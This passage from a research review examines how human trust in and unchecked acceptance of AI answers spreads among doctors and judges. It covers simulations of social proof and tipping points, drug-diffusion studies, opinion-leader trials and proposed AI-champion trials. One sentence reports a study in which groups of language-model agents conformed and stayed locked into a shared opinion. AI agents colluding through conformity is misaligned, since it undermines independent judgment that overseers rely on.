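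People may also copy one another without drawing any conclusions about the tool. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) applies to AI use Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter's idea that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must do something before she does it too. Suppose one doctor in a department of ten will accept an AI's answers unchecked whatever the others do, another will once one colleague does, another once two do, and so on up to nine. Each doctor who stops checking prompts the next, until all ten have stopped. If the second doctor needed two examples instead of one, only the first would stop checking, even though a survey would find almost no difference between the two departments' attitudes.

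### A simulation in which people can check the AI

None of these models distinguishes a doctor who uses AI carefully from one who defers to it. Biswas built a simulation that does. It has 400 simulated people, each of whom faces 100 tasks of varying difficulty. The AI's answer to each task is correct, partly correct or wrong, which scores 1, 0.5 or 0. For every task, a person compares three actions:

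| Action | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task alone | Her chance of getting it right | Effort, which is greater for hard tasks and less able people |
| Accept the AI's answer unchecked | The score she expects from the AI, which is her trust in it | A small cost of using the AI |
| Verify the AI's answer | Her trust in the AI, plus the value of errors she expects to catch and repair | The cost of using the AI, plus the effort of checking, which is greater for hard tasks |

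She usually picks the action with the highest net benefit (benefit minus costs). A number θ (theta) sets how consistently she does so. At θ = 0 she would choose at random. At θ = 10, the value in most of the simulations, she is 2.7 times as likely to choose an action as one whose net benefit is 0.1 lower, and 20 times as likely if the gap is 0.3.

She then updates her trust. When she verifies an answer, she learns how good it was and gives this full weight. When she accepts an answer unchecked, she gets a weaker signal that is biased toward optimism, because she misses some errors.

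Suppose a doctor's past experience amounts to 6 correct answers, 2 partly correct and 2 wrong. Her trust is (6 + 0.5 × 2)/10 = 0.70. The next answer is wrong. If she checks it, she adds one wrong answer to her tally, and her trust falls to 7/11, or 0.64. If she doesn't check it, she might count it as three-tenths of a partly correct answer, and her trust would fall only to 7.15/10.3, or 0.69.

This way of updating produces algorithm aversion without a rule that makes people overreact to errors. When the AI was poor, people ended with an average trust of 0.497 if they saw its errors through verification and 0.534 if they did not.

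Before anyone influenced anyone else, the quality of the AI and the difficulty of the tasks had large effects:

| | Over-reliance | Final trust | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.032 | 0.904 | 0.148 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.119 | 0.830 | 0.441 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.071 | 0.724 | 0.061 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.280 | 0.495 | 0.167 |

Over-reliance here is the average score lost by accepting imperfect answers unchecked. Regret is the average benefit lost by not choosing the best action given the true odds. Regret was highest with a good AI on hard tasks, where people relied on themselves in under 5 percent of the cases where their own answer was better. With a poor AI on hard tasks, over-reliance was higher, but regret was lower because people would have done badly alone too.

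### Sharing experiences and sharing opinions

Biswas next let people learn from their contacts, using a poor AI and hard tasks. Some groups had random networks, and others had a few very well-connected members (hubs). People in half of the groups counted each source only once, while the rest could count it repeatedly, which gives hubs extra weight. Over-reliance was between 0.30 and 0.31 in all four combinations. Sharing experiences made people's trust more alike but did not change how much the group over-relied on AI.

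Averaging leaves a group's mean trust unchanged when each member receives the same total weight from the group's members. In the chief's department the mean can change, because the four members give the chief a total weight of 2.4 and each junior only about 0.53.

Even with a dominant chief, averaging opinions doesn't raise or lower trust overall across many groups if influence is unrelated to opinion. Suppose one of the four radiologists starts at 0.9 and the others at 0.5, and the enthusiast is equally likely to be any of them. The group settles at 0.83 if she is the chief, which happens one time in four, and at 0.52 if she is a junior. The average result is 0.6, the same as the average starting opinion.

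Biswas then made the hubs unusually trusting. When people shared experiences, this raised the group's final trust only slightly, from 0.513 to 0.516, and its final over-reliance from 0.303 to 0.313. A hub's trust does not change how often the AI is right, so her contacts hear much the same results from her as from anyone else.

Hubs mattered more when people passed on their opinions:

| Hubs' initial trust in the AI | Group's final trust | Over-reliance |
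|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to how well connected they were | 0.530 | 0.299 |
| High | 0.549 | Little change |
| Low ("careful hubs") | 0.455 | 0.272 |

Trusting hubs raised the group's trust but hardly changed its behaviour, because most people were already accepting answers unchecked. Careful hubs had more effect because they lowered trust enough to make some people start verifying. These hubs started out more sceptical than everyone else but were no better at checking.

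The contrast between sharing experiences and sharing opinions may be smaller among real colleagues. Doctors who mention the AI's successes more often than its failures pass on a biased sample of their experience, which could raise a department's average trust. Biswas also notes that the result can fail if people mostly talk to colleagues whose tasks are much harder or easier than average.

### When unchecked use encourages more of it

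So far in the simulation, colleagues could affect only how much a person trusted the AI. Biswas then added social proof, which makes accepting the AI's answer unchecked more attractive when colleagues do it, whatever the person believes about the AI. The added benefit is s × π, where s is the strength of social proof and π is the share of the person's contacts, weighted by their influence on that person, who accepted an answer unchecked in the previous round.

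As s rose from 0 to 0.6, verification fell from 29 percent of choices to 0.2 percent, and over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Hubs made no difference. People almost stopped checking, although the AI had not improved and they had not become less able.

There is some evidence for social proof in people. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) describes research in which seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning about its accuracy did. But those experiments were about whether people use AI, whereas Biswas's result depends on whether they check its answers. A value of 0.6 also makes social proof very strong. If all of a person's colleagues accept answers unchecked, accepting them unchecked becomes as attractive to her as it would if her trust in the AI rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

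### The condition for a tipping point

A simpler version of the model shows when social proof could make a group change suddenly. It assumes that people are alike, that they choose only between using the AI unchecked and being careful, and that they all see the same share of the group, u, using it unchecked. Let c be the advantage of being careful when nobody else uses the AI unchecked. Unchecked use then has a net advantage of su − c.

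The rule for choosing between the options turns this advantage into a probability:

chance of unchecked use = σ(θ(su − c)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ (sigma) converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two options are equally attractive, approaches 1 when unchecked use is much better, and approaches 0 when it is much worse. The group is stable only if this chance equals the share that people already see:

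u = σ(θ(su − c))

If unchecked use rises by one percentage point, each person's chance of using the AI unchecked rises by θs × u(1 − u) points. The initial rise dies out if that is less than one point and grows if it is more. Since u(1 − u) is never more than 1/4, a group can have two stable states only if θs is greater than 4.

That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because c must also fall within a certain range. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, and the range runs from about 0.26 to 0.34. Outside it, the group always ends up in the same state. Inside it, the result depends on where the group started:

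| Advantage of being careful (c) | Unchecked use if it starts low | Unchecked use if it starts high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |

At c = 0.3, a share of 50 percent also satisfies the equation, but it is unstable. A group that starts slightly above it drifts up to 93 percent, and one that starts slightly below it drifts down to 7 percent.

A group can therefore show hysteresis, which means that it stays in a new state after the conditions that caused the change are gone. Suppose checking becomes more tedious, so that c falls slowly from 0.4. Unchecked use rises gradually to about 21 percent, then jumps to about 96 percent when c drops below 0.26. If the hospital then makes checking easier and raises c to 0.3, unchecked use falls only to 93 percent, although it was 7 percent at the same value of c on the way down. The hospital would have to raise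 c above 0.34 to bring most people back to checking.

### Why the full simulation changed smoothly

The full simulation showed neither a sudden jump nor hysteresis, even though θs reached 6. Biswas ran it at each strength of social proof with groups that began with low trust and groups that began with high trust. Both always ended at the same level of trust, even when θ was 30.

One reason is that the simulated people differed. People who are good at checking give it up later than people who find it hard, so a varied group changes a few people at a time. In the simpler model, such variation raises the minimum value of θs from 4 to 4/ρ, where ρ (rho) is a number below 1 that falls as people become more varied. If ρ were 0.6, θs would have to exceed 6.7.

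The advantage of being careful also kept shifting as tasks became easier or harder and people's trust rose or fell. A group has two stable states only while c stays in a narrow range, and these shifts kept moving c out of that range. The limited number of people added random variation, which smoothed the change further.

Biswas therefore expects over-reliance to grow gradually in practice, which could make it harder to notice. People can still end up rarely checking the AI's answers. At s = 0.3, θs is only 3, so even the simple model has no tipping point, but people in the full simulation verified the answers only 4 percent of the time.

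Hila argues that accepting AI answers unchecked can become entrenched, much as a widely used product can beat a better one. The comparison draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that such products win because people have learned to use them and others use them too. Each user saves effort by not checking AI answers, but if everyone does this, shared standards of evidence decline. Professional norms could prevent this by committing everyone to check. The argument is conceptual and is not supported by data.

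*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports hysteresis in simulated groups of AI agents, which could stay locked in a shared opinion after the pressure that produced it had gone. These agents are language models, so the result doesn't show that doctors would behave the same way. Laboratory tests of tipping points with human participants are more relevant.

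### Comparing ways to restore checking

Biswas tested three interventions with a poor AI, hard tasks and social proof at s = 0.3:

| | Verification | Over-reliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Make checking cheaper | 12% | Not reported | 0.24 |
| Weaken social proof for unchecked use | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Make colleagues' checking visible | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

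Making checking easier had the least effect because it left the social pressure in place. The most effective change was making checking visible, since each person seen checking encouraged others to check.

However, the comparison favours visible checking because that intervention was stronger. The other intervention cut the strength of social proof by 40 percent, from 0.30 to 0.18. Visible checking added a new social pull with a strength of 1.0, more than three times the pull toward unchecked use. Weaker versions of this pull produced only a partial recovery. The model also assumes that seeing colleagues check makes a person want to check. In a real hospital, a doctor might instead skip checking because she expects somebody else to do it.

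The effort of checking can still matter, despite the weak result for making it easier. When Biswas varied the simulation's parameters one at a time, verification effort affected over-reliance more than any other parameter tested if the AI was poor and the tasks were hard. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide whether to keep monitoring an AI system, and likewise finds that they are less vigilant when monitoring takes more effort. Making checking easier may work well where social pressure is weak but poorly where nobody else checks.

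### When colleagues are rivals

The models described so far all assume that people move toward their colleagues' opinions. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, also let people move away from the opinions of those they distrust. They modelled students who judge the quality of an AI tool. Some always use it for their assignments, and the others never do.

Each student gives a probability to each of 21 possible levels of the tool's quality, from 0 to 1. The true level is 0.8. After each assignment, the AI users see a score that reflects the tool's quality plus random variation, and they update their beliefs using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence. All students then compare beliefs, and each moves toward the beliefs of allies and away from those of opponents.

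In groups of ten allies, every student eventually learned the tool's true quality. Students who never used the AI settled sooner than those who did, because they heard an average of their allies' beliefs, while the users kept reacting to each new score. In one typical setting with a single AI user, that student needed about 10,000 assignments to settle and the others needed about 2,300. All of them were close to the truth by about 3,000 assignments. Doctors at the Singapore clinic, who each handled about two X-rays a week, would take nearly 30 years to see 3,000 X-rays.

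Groups of opponents also settled, but mostly on wrong answers. In 900 simulations with ten students each, only 1,479 of the 9,000 students (16 percent) were right, and only five of those had never used the AI. A student who found the right answer drove her opponents away from it. Most of the AI users were wrong too, so using the AI themselves gave them only limited protection against error.

Many real workplaces contain both allies and opponents. In 100 simulated groups of this kind, each with five AI users and five non-users, only about half of the 1,000 students settled on an answer. Of those who did, 63 percent of the users and 53 percent of the non-users were right. The students who did not settle either kept changing their minds or held steady for a while and then wavered again after a run of unusual scores.

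Rivalry looks especially harmful in the model because its students reject an opponent's view even when the evidence supports it. A surgeon who dislikes a colleague might still accept his figures on how many fractures the software missed. But the model suggests one way that two hospital departments that distrust each other could reach opposite, stable opinions of the same tool.

### When one person never changes her mind

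Bu and colleagues found that in a group of ten allies, one stubborn student who insisted that the tool's quality was 0.3 kept everyone else from settling on a value. The others wavered indefinitely between 0.3 and the true value of 0.8. If the stubborn student was right, the group settled far sooner than it would have without her, with the AI user needing about 110 assignments instead of 10,000.

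A stubborn person is even more powerful when nobody receives new evidence. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied social media users who average opinions in DeGroot's way and medical experts who never change theirs. They proved that if all the experts agree, and every user is connected to at least one expert through some chain of contacts, everyone eventually adopts the experts' opinion, even if it is wrong. In Bu's model, by contrast, the AI users' scores keep pulling the group back toward the truth, so one stubborn student can unsettle her allies but not fully win them over.

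Bu and colleagues also simulated a class of 100 students, with both allies and opponents, in which the teacher wrongly thought the tool was poor. Forty percent of the students ended up thinking the tool was poor, compared with 9 percent when the same class had no teacher. These figures come from a single simulated class, so they may not be typical.

### Fitting the models to real professionals

No model described here has been fitted to data on clinicians or judges who use AI. Biswas checked that the simulation reproduced some general patterns, such as the loss of trust after visible errors, but did not match it to the size of effects in people. Bu and colleagues leave tests against real data to future work.

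Li and colleagues came closest, but they studied medical posts on social media. They recruited 180 people online and measured how much each believed a medical statement before and after reading a post that supported it. Readers moved 18.3 percent of the way toward full belief when the sender's name included a professional title, and 0.3 percent when it did not. Experiments on AI calculate the weight of advice in the same way, so researchers could use similar experiments to measure how much weight doctors give a colleague's opinion of an AI tool. DeGroot's model assumes that this weight stays the same over time, but a single reading can't show whether it does after months of working together.

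Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2009) applied such a model to medicine in *Geographic variations in a model of physician treatment choice with social interactions*, to study why treatment differs between regions. Unlike established treatments, AI tools are updated by their developers, but Biswas and Bu both keep the AI's quality constant. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) finds that when the thing people are judging keeps changing, they learn well from neighbours only if those neighbours have sufficiently different kinds of information. A doctor whose colleagues all use the software on similar patients might therefore learn little from them about its latest version.

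To fit a model like Biswas's, researchers would need to know how often professionals check the AI's answers, how much this depends on what they see colleagues do, and how their trust changes after they use an answer with or without checking it. They could study colleagues' influence by showing randomly chosen doctors that few colleagues accept the AI's answers unchecked, and showing other doctors that many do.

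Such an experiment could also test for a tipping point. In the simple model, the logarithm of the odds of unchecked use rises by θs times any increase in the share of colleagues that a person sees doing it. Suppose doctors who saw 20 percent of colleagues accept answers unchecked did so themselves 30 percent of the time, and doctors who saw 70 percent did so 50 percent of the time. Then

θs = [ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.3/0.7)] / (0.7 − 0.2) ≈ 1.7

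That is a large effect of colleagues' behaviour, but well below the 4 needed for a tipping point. It would reach 4 only if doctors in the second group accepted answers unchecked about 76 percent of the time.

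## What senior and well-connected colleagues change

In the models, a stubborn chief or a few well-connected sceptics can change how much a whole department trusts an AI tool. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied whether influential colleagues have this much effect on real doctors, mostly by following the spread of new drugs and procedures. A doctor who hears about a new drug is in much the same position as one offered new software. She has little experience with it, the seller wants her to use it, and some of her colleagues have already tried it.

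### The spread of tetracycline

The best-known study is *Medical Innovation* (1966), by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. They used prescription records to find when 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they went to for advice. The study became a standard example of social contagion, in which people adopt something because others they know have adopted it.

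In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) argued that marketing could explain the same pattern. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every US physician in the drug's first year. It also sent sales representatives and advertised heavily in medical journals. The drug closely resembled existing antibiotics, had fewer side effects and cost the same, so doctors had little reason to consult a colleague before trying it.

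To test this explanation, Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would start in a given month. They first based the estimate on facts about the doctor and the share of the doctor's relevant colleagues who had already adopted the drug. They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, giving older pages less weight. The table shows the odds of adoption when all of a doctor's relevant colleagues had adopted, divided by the odds when none had. A value of 1 means no difference.

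| Relevant colleagues | Without advertising in the model | With advertising in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts, first measure | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Direct contacts, second measure | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Doctors with similar contacts, first measure | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Doctors with similar contacts, second measure | 2.2 | 1.0 |

When the analysis left out advertising, all four measures suggested contagion, though the first did so only weakly. Once advertising was included, none of the four was statistically significant, while Lederle's advertising was clearly associated with adoption.

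This is strong evidence that the original data can't establish contagion, but weaker evidence that there was none. Lederle's advertising rose along with the number of adopters, and its correlations with the four measures of exposure to colleagues were about 0.7 to 0.8. The advertising figure was also the same for every doctor in a given month, so its apparent effect could reflect anything else that grew over time. One estimate was still 1.7 with advertising in the model. That is a sizeable effect, but there were too few data to confirm it or rule it out.

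Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that their model doesn't separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it. The doctors' own accounts suggest that this distinction matters. 52 percent of them named sales representatives as their first source of information, and only 10 percent named colleagues. But 28 percent named colleagues as their last source before adopting the drug, more than any other source, and 5 percent named sales representatives. Colleagues may therefore have helped some doctors decide to use a drug they had already heard about from a sales representative.

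The size of any contagion was in doubt before 2001. In *Social Contagion and Innovation*, Burt (1987) concluded that contagion was not the main factor in tetracycline's spread. But at least one later reanalysis has again found that doctors' networks mattered.

Opinion leaders, the colleagues whose views on practice others seek out, seem to have adopted early because they read more. The data give little evidence that their standing was the reason. Once Van den Bulte and Lilien accounted for how many journals a doctor received, the number of colleagues who named him as an adviser or discussion partner did not help predict early adoption.

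Doctors who start using an AI tool after the same training session or software update could seem to have influenced each other when they didn't. To rule this out, researchers need the dates of training sessions, updates and sales visits, as well as the names of each doctor's colleagues.

### Peers and newer treatments

Later studies that measured marketing still found some contagion. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar and colleagues, 2011) found it after controlling for marketing and other possible causes. Its strength depended on how heavily earlier adopters used the product and on whether potential adopters saw themselves as opinion leaders. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found that both marketing and contagion affected physicians' decisions in Manhattan. It estimated the social multiplier of marketing, the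 extra effect marketing gains through contagion, at about 11 percent. If that figure is typical, contagion among colleagues accounts for only a small part of a sales campaign's effect.

Similarity between colleagues may also produce misleading results. Keating, O'Malley and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Physician Peer Influence With Subsequent Physician Adoption and Use*, addressed part of this problem in a study of bevacizumab, a cancer drug first approved in the United States in 2004. They used Medicare records to identify communities of doctors who treated the same cancer patients. They selected 829 oncologists who had not used the drug in 2005 or 2006 and compared their later use with their communities' early use.

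| Early use in the oncologist's community (2005–2006) | Patients receiving the drug from these oncologists (2007–2010) | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 10.0% | 1 |
| Middle third | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| Highest third | 13.6% | 1.64 (95% interval 1.20 to 2.25) |

All 829 oncologists started as non-users, so the result can't simply reflect groups of enthusiasts who had already adopted the drug together. Keating and colleagues also adjusted for cancer type, the patient's health, the doctor's age and practice size. But similar doctors may still respond to the same influence at different times. For example, the study did not measure marketing, so a sales campaign focused on certain communities could have affected early adopters first and their colleagues later.

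Keating and colleagues suggest that doctors need several colleagues to reinforce something new before they adopt it, which would explain why only the highest third differed. That is plausible, but three broad groups are too few to show whether the effect begins at a threshold or grows gradually.

In *Influence of peer networks on physician adoption of new drugs*, Donohue, Guclu and colleagues (2018) found that for all three drugs they studied, colleagues who shared patients with a doctor had larger effects on adoption than colleagues in the same medical group or hospital. Doctors may learn more from a colleague whose prescriptions they see in their own patients. However, doctors have more choice over where they refer patients than over who else works at their hospital. Donohue and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may choose colleagues who already think as they do, which would inflate the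 estimated effect of sharing patients.

Distance in a network also doesn't show whether doctors influence one another or are merely similar. Keating and colleagues cite research in which surgeons were more likely to order breast MRI scans if they had direct links to early adopters, and the association weakened with each further step between two surgeons. Weakening influence could explain this, but so could declining similarity, since surgeons probably have less in common with their colleagues' colleagues than with their own. *Surgeon and medical oncologist peer network effects*, which examined the uptake of a genomic test for breast cancer, found that working in the same place as adopters mattered, as well as sharing patients with them. But doctors who work in the same place may also share managers, laboratories and sales representatives, which could also explain the finding.

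### Trials of opinion leaders

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which hospitals get help from an opinion leader. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 24 randomized trials. Researchers in these trials recruited respected clinicians to encourage practices that evidence already supported, such as giving the right drugs after a heart attack or using fewer epidurals in childbirth.

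Researchers in 14 trials identified the leaders by sending clinicians a questionnaire about which colleagues were knowledgeable, humane and influential as teachers. In eight others, they asked informants who the main sources of influence were. The remaining two trials each combined two methods. In the seven trials that reported response rates, only 30 to 67 percent of clinicians returned the questionnaire, so researchers may have missed some leaders.

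Flodgren and colleagues measured how much more the leaders' hospitals improved than the comparison hospitals:

adjusted difference = difference in compliance afterwards − difference in compliance beforehand

Suppose compliance with a guideline rises from 40 to 58 percent in hospitals with a leader and from 42 to 49 percent in the others. The adjusted difference is (58 − 49) − (40 − 42) = 11 percentage points. The actual trials gave these results:

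| Comparison | Median improvement, in percentage points | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| Any programme with an opinion leader, against any comparison | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Opinion leader alone, against nothing | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leader added to other measures, against the same measures alone | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |

The first row is based on 18 trials with usable data. Many of them combined a leader with reminders, feedback or teaching materials, so the last row better shows what a leader adds to such a programme. Its median is smaller, and in some trials compliance improved slightly less with a leader than without one.

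Flodgren and colleagues have only moderate confidence that leaders improve compliance, partly because nine of the 24 trials had a high risk of bias. They could not establish whether patients did better. Sixteen trials didn't describe how often the leaders dealt with their colleagues, and most didn't clearly describe what the leaders did. In three trials, the programme involved no personal contact between the leaders and the doctors. Researchers instead faxed the doctors evidence summaries that the leaders had endorsed.

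These trials show that a respected colleague can change practice, but they don't show that the change then spreads from doctor to doctor, because the leaders or their endorsements could reach every doctor directly. The trials also promoted practices that were usually right for the eligible patients, whereas an AI tool's advice is right in some cases and wrong in others.

### Clinicians who see one another's estimates

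A group can also improve its decisions without a leader. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, tested groups in which every member had the same number of connections. They recruited 2,941 practising clinicians through a phone app and gave them written cases known to cause errors. For each case, clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a bad outcome from 0 to 100 percent and chose a treatment.

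Some clinicians worked in anonymous networks of 40, each connected to four others. After giving a risk estimate and choosing a treatment, they had two chances to revise both, each time after seeing their four contacts' average risk estimate. They never saw anyone else's choice of treatment. Clinicians in the comparison groups also answered three times, but alone. Across seven cases, there were 56 networks and 28 comparison groups.

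| | Worked alone | Worked in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of risk estimates, first answer | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy of risk estimates, final answer | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Change in the share choosing the correct treatment | +4.3 points | +7.3 points |

An accuracy of 76.3 percent means the average estimate was 23.7 percentage points from the correct risk. Clinicians working alone also improved their estimates over a second and third try, but those in the networks improved twice as much.

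The quarter of clinicians with the least accurate first estimates gained most. Their average accuracy rose by about 17 points in the networks and 9 points among those who worked alone. Those in networks were also 15 points more likely to switch from a wrong treatment to the correct one. The most accurate quarter lost about 3 points in both conditions, so hearing from weaker colleagues doesn't seem to have harmed them much.

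The clinicians had two minutes for each answer, earned up to $40 for accuracy, and could not see who their contacts were. In a real department, a junior doctor would usually know which estimate came from the chief and might give it more weight.

### Why equal networks can correct errors

Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences in how much clinicians revised their estimates. Those with accurate first estimates revised them less, so they kept moving their contacts' estimates toward the right answer. Less accurate clinicians revised more and had less influence on the group's final estimates. Some of this may have happened because clinicians close to the group's average had less reason to revise, whether or not they knew more.

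In DeGroot's averaging model, a person's influence depends on the network and on how far she moves toward her contacts' average opinion in each round. If everyone has the same number of contacts and weighs them equally, her influence is inversely proportional to the fraction of the way she moves. Someone who moves a quarter of the way each round has twice the influence of someone who moves half of the way.

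Suppose a patient's true risk is 15 percent. One doctor estimates it correctly and moves only 20 percent of the way toward her colleagues each round. Three others estimate 40, 45 and 50 percent and move 60 percent of the way. The highest estimate belongs to the department's senior doctor. If they keep revising until they agree, the result depends on whom they listen to:

| How the four doctors revise | Shared estimate |
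|---|---|
| They take a simple average of their first estimates | 37.5% |
| Everyone listens equally to the other three | 30% |
| The others listen only to the senior doctor, who listens equally to them | 35% |
| As in the previous row, but the senior doctor moves only 20 percent of the way | 41% |

In the equal network, the accurate doctor's influence weight is 0.5, because that doctor's value of 1/0.2 equals the other three doctors' values of 1/0.6 combined. When everyone listens to the senior doctor, that doctor's error counts for more. If the senior doctor is also stubborn, discussion leaves the group further from the truth than a simple average would.

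If the senior doctor had been the one who gave the right estimate, 15 percent, concentrating attention on that doctor would have helped. The danger is that colleagues give a senior doctor's opinion the same weight whether or not the doctor is right about a particular case or tool.

Centola and colleagues warn about networks with a dominant member, but they did not test one. Their warning comes from earlier research, mostly outside medicine, in which a central person's mistakes could spread through the group, though expert members sometimes helped. Centola and colleagues also did not test AI advice, and a wrong AI prediction could have given many clinicians the same initial error.

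### Colleagues on the bench

The drug studies and trials all concern health professionals, but a trial judge usually decides alone, and her colleagues may rarely see how she uses a risk score. The Harris County magistrates evidently did not decide alike despite working in the same court, though they could still have influenced one another in smaller ways.

Appeal courts are a better place to study influence, because judges often decide in panels and have to discuss the case. If a court assigns judges to panels at random, a judge can't choose colleagues who already agree with her. Researchers could then compare judges who sat with a frequent user of an AI research tool with judges who did not, and see whether their own use changed in later cases. Random assignment would remove much of the similarity problem that affects studies of doctors who share patients.

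AI training could also be used to study influence between judges, much as Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu have studied economics training for US federal judges. Researchers would need to follow colleagues who did not attend, because a change in the trained judges alone would show only that the course had worked. In the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, for example, districts with more trained judges resolved more cases, but the trained judges could have produced that gain by themselves. Comparing untrained judges who had many trained colleagues with those who had few would test more directly whether the benefits spread.

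### Senior support for AI tools

Evidence on influential colleagues and AI comes mostly from interviews. Radiologists told Chupetlovska and colleagues that they trusted a system more if reputable hospitals had adopted it or a major radiological society had endorsed it. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), clinicians also wanted their institution's endorsement, along with local testing and results they could explain. A senior cardiologist in that study said that a tool would first have to be shown to be safe on the hospital's own patients.

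If senior doctors apply that standard before they recommend a tool, their recommendation gives juniors useful evidence. But a junior may not know whether the senior doctor checked the tool's errors or merely liked a demonstration. The interviews also don't show how much either kind of recommendation would change juniors' decisions.

Junior doctors may be especially exposed to a senior colleague's mistaken enthusiasm. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, inexperienced readers were the most likely to be wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In interviews by Chupetlovska and colleagues, two radiologists worried that residents who always train with AI won't develop confidence in their own diagnoses. Such residents would be less likely to trust their own judgment over the software's, and a chief who vouched for the software would give them another reason to accept its answer.

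AI may also weaken the authority of senior doctors. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a review of qualitative studies, found that AI exposed and challenged professional hierarchies. Some health professionals welcomed this because it favoured evidence over seniority, while others felt it undervalued their abilities. A junior doctor could use an AI's answer to question a senior colleague who disagrees with it.

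Doctors can also come to favor the same tool without official support. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a 2026 survey at one US institution, 36 of 54 hospital physicians used AI in clinical work. Of those 36, 28 used OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, and four used ChatGPT. The institution had endorsed neither. Colleagues may have recommended OpenEvidence to one another, or each physician may have chosen it separately because it was designed for medicine or because its maker had reached them all. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, the same difficulty that arose with tetracycline.

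Many accounts of how to introduce AI recommend support from leaders. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* (Frimpong and Hlormenu, 2026), for example, lists institutional leadership among the factors that help. This is reasonable, but such leaders also control budgets, training and staff time. When a tool spreads after a hospital director supports it, those resources may matter more than the director's opinion.

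The same distinction applies to clinical champions, staff whom a hospital asks to promote a new tool. Flodgren and colleagues treat champions separately from opinion leaders. Management appoints a champion, whereas an opinion leader has earned colleagues' respect, and it's unclear whether champions work through respect or through managers' authority. The median improvement of 10.8 percentage points in the opinion-leader trials is therefore not an estimate of what an AI champion would achieve.

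### What a trial of AI champions could show

A hospital group could test the effect of champions by assigning them at random. It would first ask clinicians in every department whose advice they valued, then choose departments by lottery and recruit the valued colleagues there as champions. It would need to identify these colleagues before the lottery because departments with a willing enthusiast probably differ from the rest. It would also have to assign whole departments, since doctors in the same department talk to one another.

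Assigning departments reduces the amount of information the trial provides. Suppose it included 20 departments of 30 doctors each, and 5 percent of the variation in how doctors use AI came from differences between departments. The 600 doctors would then be worth only about

600 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 245

doctors assigned individually. A trial in two or three departments could easily mistake an ordinary difference between them for the champion's effect.

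The hospital group would also have to measure more than how often clinicians use AI. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya used an AI assistant in 47 percent of visits eight months after its introduction, and some skipped it when they felt confident. If champions raised use by 10.8 percentage points, to about 58 percent of visits, adoption would count as a success, but the increase wouldn't show whether clinicians had started using the assistant in the visits where they needed it.

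The 100-case example of a doctor reading X-rays shows what else to measure. Before any champion arrives, the doctor accepts 20 of the AI's 25 corrections and 6 of its 10 misleading answers. One champion then tells doctors to trust the software, while another teaches them how to recognise its mistakes. Their effects might be as follows:

| | Corrections accepted (of 25) | Misleading answers accepted (of 10) | Final answers that match the AI's | Correct final answers |
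|---|---|---|---|---|
| No champion | 20 | 6 | 91 | 84 |
| Champion who promotes trust | 23 | 9 | 97 | 84 |
| Champion who teaches checking | 23 | 4 | 92 | 89 |

The first champion greatly increases agreement with the AI but does not improve accuracy. With the second, colleagues give five more correct answers but agree with the AI in only one more case, so a hospital that tracked override rates would probably judge the second champion a failure. The trial would have to measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to detect the difference.

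Random assignment could also show whether influence spreads beyond the champion. Researchers could again use a lottery, this time to leave some doctors in each department out of the champion's sessions, and then track those doctors' decisions. If their decisions also changed, and changed more among those who worked closely with colleagues who had attended, that would be direct evidence that reliance on AI passes from one clinician to another.

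## Whether deference tips suddenly and whether it lasts

If reliance on AI does pass from one clinician to another, it could build up in a department over years or take over within weeks, and whether it lasts is a separate question. A department might gradually stop checking the software's answers and never start again, or it might stop within a month and be back to its old ways a year later. In the simplest model of social proof, one condition could produce both a tipping point and hysteresis, but Biswas's fuller simulation showed neither.

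### A minority that overturned a convention

The best evidence that groups of people can tip comes from a naming game. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. If the names matched, each player earned 10 cents; if not, each lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw the name their partner had typed, but not who the partner was.

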